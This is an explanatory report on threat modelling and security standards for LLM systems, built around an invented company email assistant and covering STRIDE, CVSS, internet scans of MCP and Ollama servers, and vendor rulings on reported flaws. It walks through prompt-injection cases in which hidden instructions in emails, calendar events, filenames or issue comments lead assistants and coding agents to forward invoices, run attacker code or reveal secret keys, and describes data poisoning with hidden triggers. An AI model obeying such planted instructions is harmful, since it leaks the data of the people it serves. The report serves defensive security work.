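# Security standards for large language models: why practice differs, and what a shared threat-modelling framework would need

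## What threat modelling is, and what language models change

Threat modelling is a structured way to work out what could go wrong with a given system, what to do about it, and whether the response is enough. Software engineers have practised it since at least the late 1990s, mostly at the design stage, when they can correct a mistake by redrawing a diagram instead of rewriting a product. The result is a threat model, which describes the system, the attackers its designers had in mind, the threats they found and what they chose to do about each. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, defines the activity as "analyzing representations of a system" to bring out concerns about security and privacy. Because threat modellers work from a representation, they tend to overlook any part of the system that it leaves out.

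Large language models (LLMs) make threat modelling harder. An LLM is trained on text and produces text, but the software around it can also let it take actions, such as looking up a file, running a query or sending a message. An organisation has to protect the whole AI system, which includes the model and its software, data, tools and people. Organisations do this in very different ways, and they have no agreed method for deciding what an attacker could do to such a system. This is partly because LLMs break assumptions that older methods depend on, and partly just because people use the word "framework" for documents with quite different purposes.

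### The four questions

Most current practice can be reduced to four questions. A team describes the system ("what are we working on?"), identifies threats ("what can go wrong?"), chooses a response to each ("what are we going to do about it?"), and reviews its work ("did we do a good job?"). Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, traces the wording to revisions made between 2006 and 2014 and defends it in detail. Asking "what are we building?" instead leads a team to analyse everything, including parts it finished long ago and can no longer easily change. Similarly, asking "how are we going to fix that?" rules out other valid responses, such as dropping the feature, passing the risk to someone else, or accepting it. The four questions don't depend on a particular technology, and one of Shostack's examples is crossing a busy street.

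The last question is the hardest to answer. In *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article on Microsoft's method, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues conceded that nobody had a well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. Teams use proxies instead. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Question 4* advises listing the design decisions that the analysis changed, or having an internal or external team probe the system. The Manifesto asks only whether the team did a "good enough" job. Shostack thinks this is fine for beginners but worries that it takes attention off the long term.

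### The email assistant and its diagram

Teams usually answer the first question by drawing a data flow diagram. Microsoft's version has processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases), data flows (the arrows between them) and interactors (the people and outside services at the edges). Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries, where data or control passes between parts that the team trusts to different degrees. Hernan and colleagues admit that trust boundaries are perhaps the most subjective of these symbols, but their working definition is that you don't trust what's on the other side.

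Take an invented system, a company's email assistant. An employee types "find out what the supplier wants for the March order and reply that we accept", and the assistant does it. It has these parts:

- The hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers. The company sends text and gets text back. It sees neither the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) nor the training data.
- The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company wrote and that its software puts in front of every request. One of them might be never to send attachments outside the company.
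- The user, an employee with an account.
- The inbox, which holds messages from colleagues and from anybody else in the world who has the address.
- Document search, which finds passages in the company's files and pastes them into the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.
- Memory: notes that the assistant saves in one session and loads in the next.
- The send-mail tool, a piece of ordinary code that sends a message whenever the model's output contains a request in the right format.

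One more part is easy to overlook because it looks like routine code. For each request, this code joins the system prompt, the saved notes, the employee's words and any results from the inbox and document search into one long text, and sends it to the provider. The model returns more text. If that text requests a tool, the code runs the tool, appends the result and sends everything back to the model, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. This loop makes the assistant an agent, an LLM connected to tools so that it can carry out several steps towards a goal. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises treating prompt assembly as a security boundary in its own right, because trust assumptions accumulate there without anyone deciding on them.

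But a first attempt at the diagram would probably put one trust boundary between the outside world and the inbox, another between the employee and the assistant, and a third between the company and the model provider. The arrow from the inbox to the prompt-assembly code would cross no boundary, since both ends belong to the company.

### Running STRIDE over it

For the second question, many teams use STRIDE, a mnemonic for six kinds of software threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Analysts examine each element of the diagram in turn. In the scheme that Hernan and colleagues describe, a process is open to all six threats; a data store or data flow is open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service; and an interactor is open to spoofing and repudiation. Each threat has a matching security property that guards against it.

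| Threat | Property that guards against it | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An outsider logs in as an employee |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone edits a contract in the document store, or a note in memory |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee denies having asked for a message, and no log settles it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Document search returns salary files to someone with no right to see them |
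| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of very long messages uses up the company's quota with the provider |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Somebody gets the assistant to do what their own account cannot |

These findings are useful, and a team would be wrong to skip them for more exotic ones. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences and concludes that LLM systems inherit the threats of common software and add new ones. In one of its examples, ChatGPT leaked active users' names, email addresses and payment details through a problem in an open-source component, which did not require anyone to manipulate the model.

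The model fits the scheme less well. To the company it is an outside service, so it goes on the diagram as an interactor, and only two threats apply to an interactor. Someone could impersonate the provider, or the provider could deny having returned a given answer. Neither is what worries people about LLMs. If the company draws the model as a process instead, all six threats apply, but the company then has to account for threats inside a program it cannot inspect. In a separate paper, Shostack looks at threat modelling by people who did not create the system and who have different information and choices from those who did. Any company that rents a model is partly in that position.

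### Instructions and data in one stream

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A database that receives a parameterised query treats whatever a visitor typed into a web form as a value to look up, even if the visitor typed a command. LLMs have no equivalent separation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) traces many of the weaknesses in LLM applications to the fact that data and instructions do not reach the model through separate channels. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, states that inside the model there is only ever the "next token", the next fragment of text to predict.

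Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user. An employee, or a thief with an employee's password, might type something that overrides the system prompt to lift the ban on outside attachments or make the model reveal its instructions. Extracting the instructions is often not difficult. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of prompts for certain model and dataset pairs.

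In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text somewhere the model will read it. David C's example is a job applicant whose CV contains hidden words telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. An attacker targeting the email assistant only has to send an email with an instruction below the signature to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The instruction then enters the prompt alongside the employee's real request.

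That email does not fit neatly into STRIDE's categories. The attacker can write under their own name, so no spoofing is needed, and it is hard to call the email tampering, because an inbox is meant to accept mail from strangers. The result is certainly information disclosure and arguably elevation of privilege, so a careful analyst would record the threat. But authorisation is the property that guards against elevation of privilege, and here an authorisation check passes because the assistant has permission to send mail. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C argues that an LLM is "inherently confusable", and that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that parameterised queries gave to databases.

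The diagram adds to the problem. The hostile text travels along the arrow from inbox to prompt, which crosses no trust boundary. In 2006, Hernan and colleagues advised spending less effort on flows inside a boundary than on exposed ones, which was reasonable at the time. A team can redraw the boundary, but it has to know to do so, and nothing in STRIDE draws attention to the need.

If the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions, the third question becomes how to limit the damage. *Excessive agency* is the usual name for giving a model more tools, more permissions or less supervision than its task requires. It is a design fault rather than an attack, and it determines how much a successful injection can achieve. David C passes on the rule that when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The email assistant, for example, would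 lose access to its send-mail tool once a stranger's message was in the prompt.

That is safe, but it makes the assistant considerably less useful, since much of its work is answering strangers. A softer version keeps the tool and makes the employee approve each message. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends this sort of approval for high-risk actions, and lists the added delay and the overhead of human approval among the drawbacks. How much usefulness to give up is as much a business judgement as a security one, and two competent teams could easily decide differently.

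### Outputs that vary between runs

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* assumed that the threats to an element are permanent, provided the diagram is accurate and the design stays the same. The list of threats to the email assistant may well stay the same, but how the model responds to them changes. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, and the provider can update the model without any change to the company's diagram.

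Testing can miss attacks that rarely succeed. Suppose a malicious email succeeds one time in a thousand, independently on each try. A tester who runs it a hundred times will never see it succeed about 90% of the time (0.999 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.905). An attacker who sends a thousand copies has about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who adjusts the wording after each failure should do better.

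Microsoft's security staff prioritise risks by severity alone, rather than by the traditional method of multiplying impact by likelihood, because in a service with a worldwide user base, a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day. They use likelihood to choose the form of the response, with human review for rare and severe failures and automated controls for frequent ones. They also count harm that involves no attacker, such as an assistant confidently quoting a customer the wrong price, which none of STRIDE's six categories covers.

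The fourth question needs asking again after launch. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports a security model in which operators continuously monitor and update AI systems. The proof extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

### Training data that nobody can read

An LLM's behaviour also depends on its training data, which is too large for anyone to check line by line. NIST quotes an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of text. Developers collect much of this text from public web pages that other people control.

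*Data poisoning* means adding or altering training examples so that the model later misbehaves, sometimes only when a particular trigger phrase appears. An attacker can, for example, buy some of the web domains on a dataset's published list of addresses and replace their content. Developers can detect this by comparing each download with a cryptographic fingerprint from the dataset's publisher, but NIST warns that finding poisoned examples in a large corpus may be very difficult. Researchers have shown that hidden triggers can survive later fine-tuning and safety training.

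In *training-data leakage*, the reverse problem, the model reproduces text it memorised in training, which may include names, addresses or whole passages. Attackers do better the more they already know. Researchers recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by supplying a single sentence and letting the model continue. This matters to the company with the email assistant mostly if it or its provider fine-tunes a model on the company's mail.

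*Model theft* means copying a model's weights or reconstructing part of the model from its answers to queries, which NIST calls model extraction. Published attacks on commercial LLMs have recovered previously unknown internal dimensions and one layer, which is far from a working copy. Theft harms the provider first, but it can also harm the provider's customers, because an attacker who knows a model's weights can prepare stronger attacks on every system that uses it.

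An analyst could correctly file data poisoning under tampering with a data store, but the store is on the provider's premises and does not appear on the company's diagram, so the company cannot act on the entry. NIST more usefully suggests treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that bad output can do only limited harm. For the email assistant, that means looking again at the send-mail tool and who has to approve its use.

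### Five kinds of document called "frameworks"

STRIDE needs to be supplemented for LLMs, and many documents try to do this. They differ in kind, and the four questions are a good way to classify them. The *Threat Modeling Project* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, already sorts techniques by which of the questions they help answer.

A *taxonomy* is a named and ordered set of attack types. NIST's is the obvious example, and in November NIST (2026) published a draft of a new edition that concentrates on agents. A taxonomy helps answer "what can go wrong?" in general, but it does not show how to analyse a particular system. An *analysis method* is a series of steps for finding a particular system's threats. STRIDE with a data flow diagram is one, and practitioners have since proposed others for LLMs. A *catalogue of controls* lists technical or organisational safeguards,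 such as logging every tool call, which are possible answers to "what are we going to do about it?"

A *requirements standard* sets out what an organisation must do, in terms that an outsider can check. In effect, it is somebody else's view of what counts as good enough. The European standards body ETSI has published one for AI, and David C arranges his advice to match it. A *severity score*, such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates a flaw that somebody has already found and helps a team decide which flaws to deal with first.

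Many documents mix these kinds. NIST's taxonomy discusses mitigations at length, and Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* pairs each STRIDE category with a category of security control. But most documents have one main purpose, and much of the confusion about LLM security standards comes from comparing documents of different kinds. For example, whether NIST's taxonomy covers more than STRIDE has no sensible answer, because the taxonomy is a list of attacks and STRIDE is a method for examining a system.

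The same confusion affects what people ask for. At a workshop in January, NIST (2026) reported hearing from security professionals that much work was under way but that it had no consistent taxonomy. The complaint is fair, and a common vocabulary would help, but teams would still have to draw their own diagrams. They would also have to do so under a requirements standard, because the company could meet every requirement and still not know whether a stranger's email can trigger the send-mail tool.

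## How unevenly deployed models and agents are secured

Since 2025, researchers have studied how well organisations secure their LLM systems by probing services over the internet, reading what developers publish, and asking the people who run the systems. Their results show wide differences in practice, but can't be combined into one measure because the studies looked at different systems and counted different things.

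### Six goals for a rented model

Many companies, including the one with the email assistant, rent a model instead of running one themselves. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of rented models: 52 on attacks, 50 on defences, and 18 measurements or benchmarks. It defines six security goals, then grades defences and published frameworks, not named providers. The table applies the goals to the email assistant. Some studies count towards more than one goal.

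| Goal | What it requires | A failure in the email assistant | Studies, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and application confidentiality | Weights, model identity and system prompts stay private | A user gets it to print its system prompt | 25 |
| User and data confidentiality | Prompts, outputs and training data reach nobody unauthorised | Another of the provider's customers works out part of a prompt | 46 |
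| Behavioural integrity | The model keeps to the provider's policy and to the ranking of developer over user | A stranger's email makes it forward invoices | 53 |
| Service integrity | The model and the bill match the contract, and model files run no hidden code | A reseller swaps in a cheaper model | 7 |
| Availability and cost | The service stays responsive and affordable under hostile input | A puzzle hidden in an email sets off a very long and expensive calculation | 5 |
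| Accountability and provenance | People can trace outputs and audit behaviour | Nobody can show which model accepted the supplier's price | 5 |

Only 16 studies deal with any of the last three goals. The real imbalance is probably larger, because the reviewers took only a sample of the large literature on behavioural integrity and ran extra searches for work on service integrity and cost. Researchers also test attacks more realistically than defences. About 64% of the attack and measurement studies included a commercial service, compared with 30% of the defence studies. As a result, a company that reads about a promising defence often can't tell whether it would work on the service it rents.

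One audit in the review directly compares providers. A provider can respond faster by storing the computation for the opening of a prompt and reusing it when another prompt begins the same way. If users share this cache, a customer can guess how somebody else's prompt begins and check the guess by timing the reply. Gu and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers in late 2024 and detected this kind of caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache between users. These providers may have changed their settings since, but a company that draws its provider as one box on a data flow diagram would not have noticed this difference between providers.

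### Which model answered, and what did it cost?

Zhou, Luo and colleagues argue that service integrity is missing from earlier taxonomies, and they define it formally. Write M\*(x) for the distribution of answers that the contracted model would give to an input x, and S(x) for the distribution that the service actually gives. The service must satisfy two conditions for every input:

- D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε, where D is an agreed measure of distance and ε allows for harmless numerical differences between machines.
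- c(S, x) = π(τ(x)), where c is the bill, τ is the number of tokens that the service really used, and π is the published price.

A provider breaks the first condition by substituting a cheaper model, or by compressing the right one so heavily that its answers change. It breaks the second by overstating the token count. A customer who sees only individual answers can't detect either violation. The count is especially hard to check for reasoning models because they produce hidden reasoning before they answer. Customers pay for that reasoning, which is often more than ten times as long as the answer.

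There is evidence that some services deviate from the models they advertise. In mid-2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared 31 endpoints (a provider's address for a particular model) with the original weights of four Llama models from Meta, and 11 gave measurably different distributions of answers. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, which offer access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it. They sent each endpoint set questions and compared the answers with the known "fingerprints" of different models, and 11 endpoints failed. On a medical benchmark, the product that resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37%, while Google's own service scored about 84%.

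Neither result proves fraud. Zhang and colleagues stress that a fingerprint match is evidence of substitution but not proof, and they don't extend the finding to the 14 other resellers they identified. A company that buys directly from the model's developer presumably runs less risk. But the 17 resellers appear in 187 research papers, so even researchers who study models had relied on them.

Honest providers also choose different decoding and serving settings, which shift a model's answers slightly and make cheating harder to spot. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents an audit method that allows for these differences. On 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a provider replaced a tenth of its responses with another model's, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 test settings. The method would be useful to a specialist auditor, but a company with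 one email assistant is unlikely to run it.

None of the frameworks that Zhou, Luo and colleagues examined requires that customers be able to verify which model handled a request or how many tokens the provider billed. They compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations with the six goals, clause by clause. These included OWASP's list of the top risks for LLM applications, MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attack techniques), NIST's risk-management documents, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. A framework counted as covering a goal if it named concrete threats or requirements, and as partly covering it if it dealt only with general governance or a neighbouring topic. OWASP's list has concrete entries for four of the goals. No framework more than partly covered service integrity, and those that did so mostly warned about malicious files or third-party components.

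The gap is more serious in ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, which could have included such a requirement, than in ATLAS, which could at most list model substitution as an attack. The ratings are also one team's reading of the texts and don't measure how carefully anyone follows them.

The company cannot easily fill the gap itself. Twenty of the 50 defences in the review protect customers against a curious or dishonest provider, but customers can deploy only six of those without the provider's help. Five of the six disguise or hold back sensitive parts of a prompt before it leaves the company. The sixth is the test that Gao, Liang and Guestrin used, which compares samples from the service with samples from a trusted copy of the model. Customers have no trusted copy of a closed model, so the test can only show them that the service has changed since the previous test. It cannot check whether a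 bill is correct. The strongest protections, which rely on cryptography or special hardware, all need the provider's cooperation.

### What agent developers disclose

Developers could make up for some of this by publishing their own tests. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. They chose the agents from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose products that could act with limited supervision and had many users or a major company behind them. Seven annotators filled in 45 fields for each agent from documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations, and a second annotator checked every entry.

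Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The team found no public information for 135 of them. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. This distinction matters for the email assistant because a provider can test a model thoroughly in conversation and learn little about what happens when the same model has a tool for sending email and reads a stranger's message.

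The amount of safety information available varies widely between developers. Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had it in one. For business platforms, 66% of the fields were empty, compared with 44% for chat products, and a company would probably use a business platform to build an email assistant. Nine agents have documented sandboxing, meaning that the agent runs in an isolated environment, and the team found no guardrails of any kind for another nine. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks the user to approve sensitive steps such as a purchase. Perplexity's Comet browser runs without intervention once the user has submitted a request, and security researchers found several prompt injection flaws in it during 2025.

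A product with an empty field may still be protected. The annotators wrote "none found" when they found no public information, and "none" only when they had confirmed absence. A developer may test extensively and keep the results private, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside firm penetration-tested its Breeze agents, but publishes neither the method nor the findings. Staufer and colleagues gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, but only four developers sent substantive comments. The researchers ran no tests of their own, and they left out specialised agents and those that companies use only internally. When a developer doesn't disclose its testing, buyers still have to guess what the product can withstand, much as if it had not been tested.

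### Tool servers and models that anyone can reach

Internet scans do not depend on disclosure, because the researcher contacts the system directly. Several recent scans cover servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect LLM applications with outside tools and data. Twenty of the 30 agents in the Index support MCP. The company might use an MCP server to let its email assistant look up customer records.

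For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices. They sent each address the message that opens an MCP session and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake. Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% made their tools available to anyone without a login, 29% required a fixed key or token, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant one service limited access to an account on another.

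The 40% figure probably overstates the danger, because most of the open servers the team sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which its operators had mistakenly put online without a login. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The team also tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth logins in detail and found at least one flaw in each. They could not test most of the other OAuth servers, so this result cannot be generalized to all of them.

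Other scans give very different figures, partly because they define the problem differently. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of the MCP servers tested lacked OAuth, a measure that counts a server as a failure even if it requires a secret key. Counted the same way, the share in the earlier scan would be about 70%, so the choice of servers must explain much of the remaining gap. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the published source code of 14,353 servers and found signs of unauthenticated network exposure in 9.57%. Source code shows what a server could expose, but not how its operator has set it up.

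Kraishan also found changes that a single scan would miss. Among servers with more than one version in the public registry, 40.6% had silently changed what they advertised, and 4.2% had moved their connection to a different host while keeping the same registered identity. The protocol does not alert anyone who has already installed the server to such a move. A company could review and approve its customer-records server in January and by March be sending data to a different host without having changed anything itself.

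People who run their own models make similar mistakes. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, accepts connections only from the same machine by default, but one setting opens it to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 reachable Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Fewer were online at any one time, since 36% of the hosts appeared only once. A persistent 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. More than 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which shows that the model can request tools, but not that the owner has connected any. An earlier and broader scan, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), found 320,102 public services across 15 serving frameworks. Common faults included weak encryption and unauthenticated access to critical operations.

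Scans of this kind cannot detect systems behind a company firewall, which may be better protected or just hidden. But they show that thousands of operators did not require a login, a control that isn't specific to language models.

### What organisations say they check

The main evidence on systems that nobody can scan is what organisations report about themselves. In a survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of respondents said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Some 40% reported periodic reviews, 24% a single assessment, and about a third no process. The survey covered 804 executives, academics and cybersecurity leaders in 92 countries, according to *AB*, a magazine for accountants.

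The UK government's figures are much lower. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from DSIT and the Home Office, covered a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of that group, 24% had cyber security practices for managing the risks, or roughly 7% of all businesses.

The two surveys' findings are compatible. The Forum's respondents include many senior people with a professional interest in security, while the British survey represents mostly very small firms. The British percentage also includes businesses that were only considering AI and had none to secure yet, so the share among actual users may be higher. The Forum's question also covers very different kinds of process. A company that sends its supplier a two-page questionnaire and one that spends a month attacking its own email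 assistant could both truthfully answer yes.

Respondents also may not know the answer. The British interviewers asked to speak to the person with most responsibility for cyber security, and 18% of businesses still couldn't say whether they followed any of three well-known security standards. The rise from 37% to 64% probably reflects a real increase in attention to AI security, but the 64% does not measure how many organisations have secure tools.

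### Who is supposed to cover which threat

Some of this unevenness is reasonable, since a demonstration server with invented data doesn't need the protection of a payroll system. Some is carelessness, as when an owner who alone controls the model, the software and the network settings leaves an Ollama host exposed. But much of the evidence suggests that unevenness also arises because several organisations share responsibility for one system. A model provider trains and serves the model, an application developer adds prompts and tools, and a deployer connects the result to its own data and staff. Each can assume that another has covered a threat.

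None of these researchers tested that explanation directly, but several describe the conditions for it. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents, such as those from Salesforce and Zapier, generally offer guardrails as optional modules and leave customers to configure them. Customers do this without being able to inspect the model, and for uses that the platform company can't always foresee. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that the ownership of AI systems is poorly specified, so it is unclear whether to hold developers or customers accountable. In the British survey, 38% of businesses said that they bought software from established companies, so security was not a major concern in those purchases. The question covered all software, but there is little reason to think that buyers are stricter about AI products.

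Suppose the company had bought its email assistant from one of these platforms instead of writing it. A stranger sends a message containing an instruction to forward the last ten invoices. The model provider has trained the model to resist such instructions, but expects application developers to restrict the tools because training will sometimes fail. The platform offers an approval step for outgoing mail and expects customers to switch it on where they need it. The company leaves it off because it expects a product from a well-known supplier to be safe as delivered. The assistant forwards the invoices, even though all three organisations acted defensibly. The company could have found the gap by asking both suppliers who was meant to stop a hostile email, but few companies would probably ask, since only 15% of British businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers, according to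 DSIT and Home Office figures.

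## The same kind of flaw, judged differently by different vendors

Who is meant to stop a hostile email becomes an urgent question when a researcher shows a vendor that one works. The vendor then has to decide whether the flaw counts as a vulnerability, and therefore whether to fix it, pay the finder and warn customers. Vendors have judged prompt injection very differently, in one case after the same researchers reported a single attack pattern to three of them.

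For ordinary software, public records help settle such cases. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) gives each disclosed flaw a number so that everyone can identify it, and many vendors assign the numbers for their own products. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts flaws by the mistake behind them, and CVSS rates their severity. NIST runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which collects CVE records and often adds its own score. But a flaw enters these records only if someone with the authority to assign a number accepts that it is a flaw.

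### Four reports and their rulings

Microsoft accepted the best-known report. Researchers at Aim Security spent about three months reverse-engineering Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's mail and files, and found a flaw they named EchoLeak. Aim Security's cofounder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions could make Copilot extract sensitive data from internal files and then conceal where the instructions had come from. The flaw closely resembles the one in the invented email assistant. Microsoft fixed it and published it in June 2025 with a severity score of 9.3, which is rated critical (OpenCVE, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025).

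In October 2025, Google declined to fix a flaw in Gemini reported by the security company FireTail, which had hidden instructions in characters that a person can't see on the screen but a model still reads. Gemini picks up such text when it summarises an email, according to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*. Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that a person still has to be fooled, and that a fix would not make users less prone to such attacks. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that FireTail found the same weakness in DeepSeek and Grok, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack. A defence therefore seems feasible, although Google could still be right that scammers would find other ways to deceive people.

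In February 2026 Anthropic declined a report with much worse consequences. Claude Desktop Extensions connect Claude to other services and to programs on the user's computer. The extensions run on that computer with the user's full privileges and no sandbox. In LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, researchers put instructions in a calendar event and asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude passed the instructions to a different extension, which ran the attacker's code. Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", because users choose which extensions to install and what to permit. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the user has allowed the tools to run without permission prompts. Roy Paz of LayerX, who gave the flaw the maximum score of 10.0, replied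 in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. He said that AI providers don't see themselves as responsible for their users' security, and called for a shared-responsibility model that makes clear who protects which layer.

The most direct comparison came in April 2026, when Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University published an attack on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The agents read titles and comments that outsiders can write, and they run in the same environment as secret keys. Hostile text in a comment could make each agent reveal the keys. All three vendors confirmed the finding, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, and then treated it differently:

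- Anthropic classified it as critical, blocked one tool and paid $100. It later raised its score from 9.3 to 9.4, according to a story from The Register that ThreatCluster reproduces.
- Google paid $1,337 and added protective instructions to the system prompt.
- GitHub paid $500 and classified the issue as a known architectural limitation.

Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the vendors assigned a CVE number or published an advisory. Guan objected that some users were still running a vulnerable version. Without a CVE number, those users' scanning tools had no record to match.

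### What the vendors disagree about

Some of the difference between these rulings is justified. In GitHub's case the victim had to assign the hostile item to Copilot by hand, whereas the other two agents started automatically. But GitHub's stated reason was about the architecture. Guan largely agrees with its diagnosis, saying that the injection "is not a bug" and that the agent is designed to process this text. GitHub concluded that he had found nothing new, while Guan concluded that the vendors should remove tools and secrets the agents didn't need. He complained that the fixes at Anthropic and Google had left most of that access in place.

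Anthropic's argument about the desktop extensions is based on user consent. It's reasonable up to a point, because someone who installs a program that can run commands has accepted a risk, and Anthropic can't vet everything on that person's computer. LayerX answers that the user agreed separately to reading a calendar and running code, but never agreed that text from the calendar could trigger code. They disagree about whether permission to use each tool includes permission to combine them. CVE and CVSS can't settle that, because it depends on what the vendor promised to protect.

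Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a similar problem from 2025, an injection hidden in a filename. Copilot's vendor did not regard it as a security issue because it thought an existing feature, Workspace Trust, should deal with it. Workspace Trust asks users whether they trust a project before they work in it. A user who clicks yes has probably thought much more about the project's code than its filenames.

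Even a single vendor can be inconsistent. On 25 October 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to make Claude send a user's files to an attacker. Anthropic's reporting channel closed the report as a model safety issue, then told Rehberger after publication that the flaw was in scope, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic also accepted a report that its coding action for GitHub could be hijacked, fixed the core problem within four days and paid $4,800, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action*. It rated the severity of that flaw 7.8, but had paid only $100 for the flaw it rated 9.4.

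These cases show that a vendor's decision about a reported flaw can depend on what it sees as its own responsibility, even when nobody disputes that the attack works. We can't infer from them how often vendors reject reports, because researchers have more reason to publicise a refusal than a quiet fix, and LayerX and FireTail both sell security products.

### How CVSS produces a score

CVSS, maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is supposed to make severity comparable once a vendor has accepted a flaw. Version 3.1 is still widely used, and Microsoft and the NVD both used it to score EchoLeak. A scorer answers eight questions, and each answer has a fixed weight.

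Four answers measure how easy the attack is: where the attacker must be (attack vector, AV), whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control (attack complexity, AC), what account the attacker needs (privileges required, PR) and whether another person must act (user interaction, UI). Three measure the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The last, scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the part of the system whose security rules cover the flawed component.

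The formula combines them as follows:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Combined loss L = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact, with scope unchanged = 6.42 × L
- Impact, with scope changed = 7.52 × (L − 0.029) − 3.25 × (L − 0.02)^15
- Base score, with scope unchanged = Impact + Exploitability
- Base score, with scope changed = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)

The scorer caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero or less, the score is 0. Scores from 4.0 are medium, from 7.0 high and from 9.0 critical.

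Suppose a stranger's message makes the email assistant send a confidential contract to an outside address. The attacker works over the internet (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), has no account (0.85) and doesn't need anyone to click on anything (0.85). Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. The loss of confidentiality is high (0.56), and nothing is altered or shut down, so L is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. If the scope is unchanged, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The total is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5.

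### Three answers that scorers can defend either way

The arithmetic is exact, but an LLM makes several of the answers debatable. For attack complexity, one scorer could choose "high" because the model's output varies and the attacker can't control whether the injection works on a given run. Another could choose "low" because the attacker can send the email again. Scorers could also disagree about user interaction. The employee never opens the hostile message, but may have to ask the assistant a question before it reads the inbox. One scorer would count that question as a necessary action by the victim, and another would treat it as normal use of the assistant.

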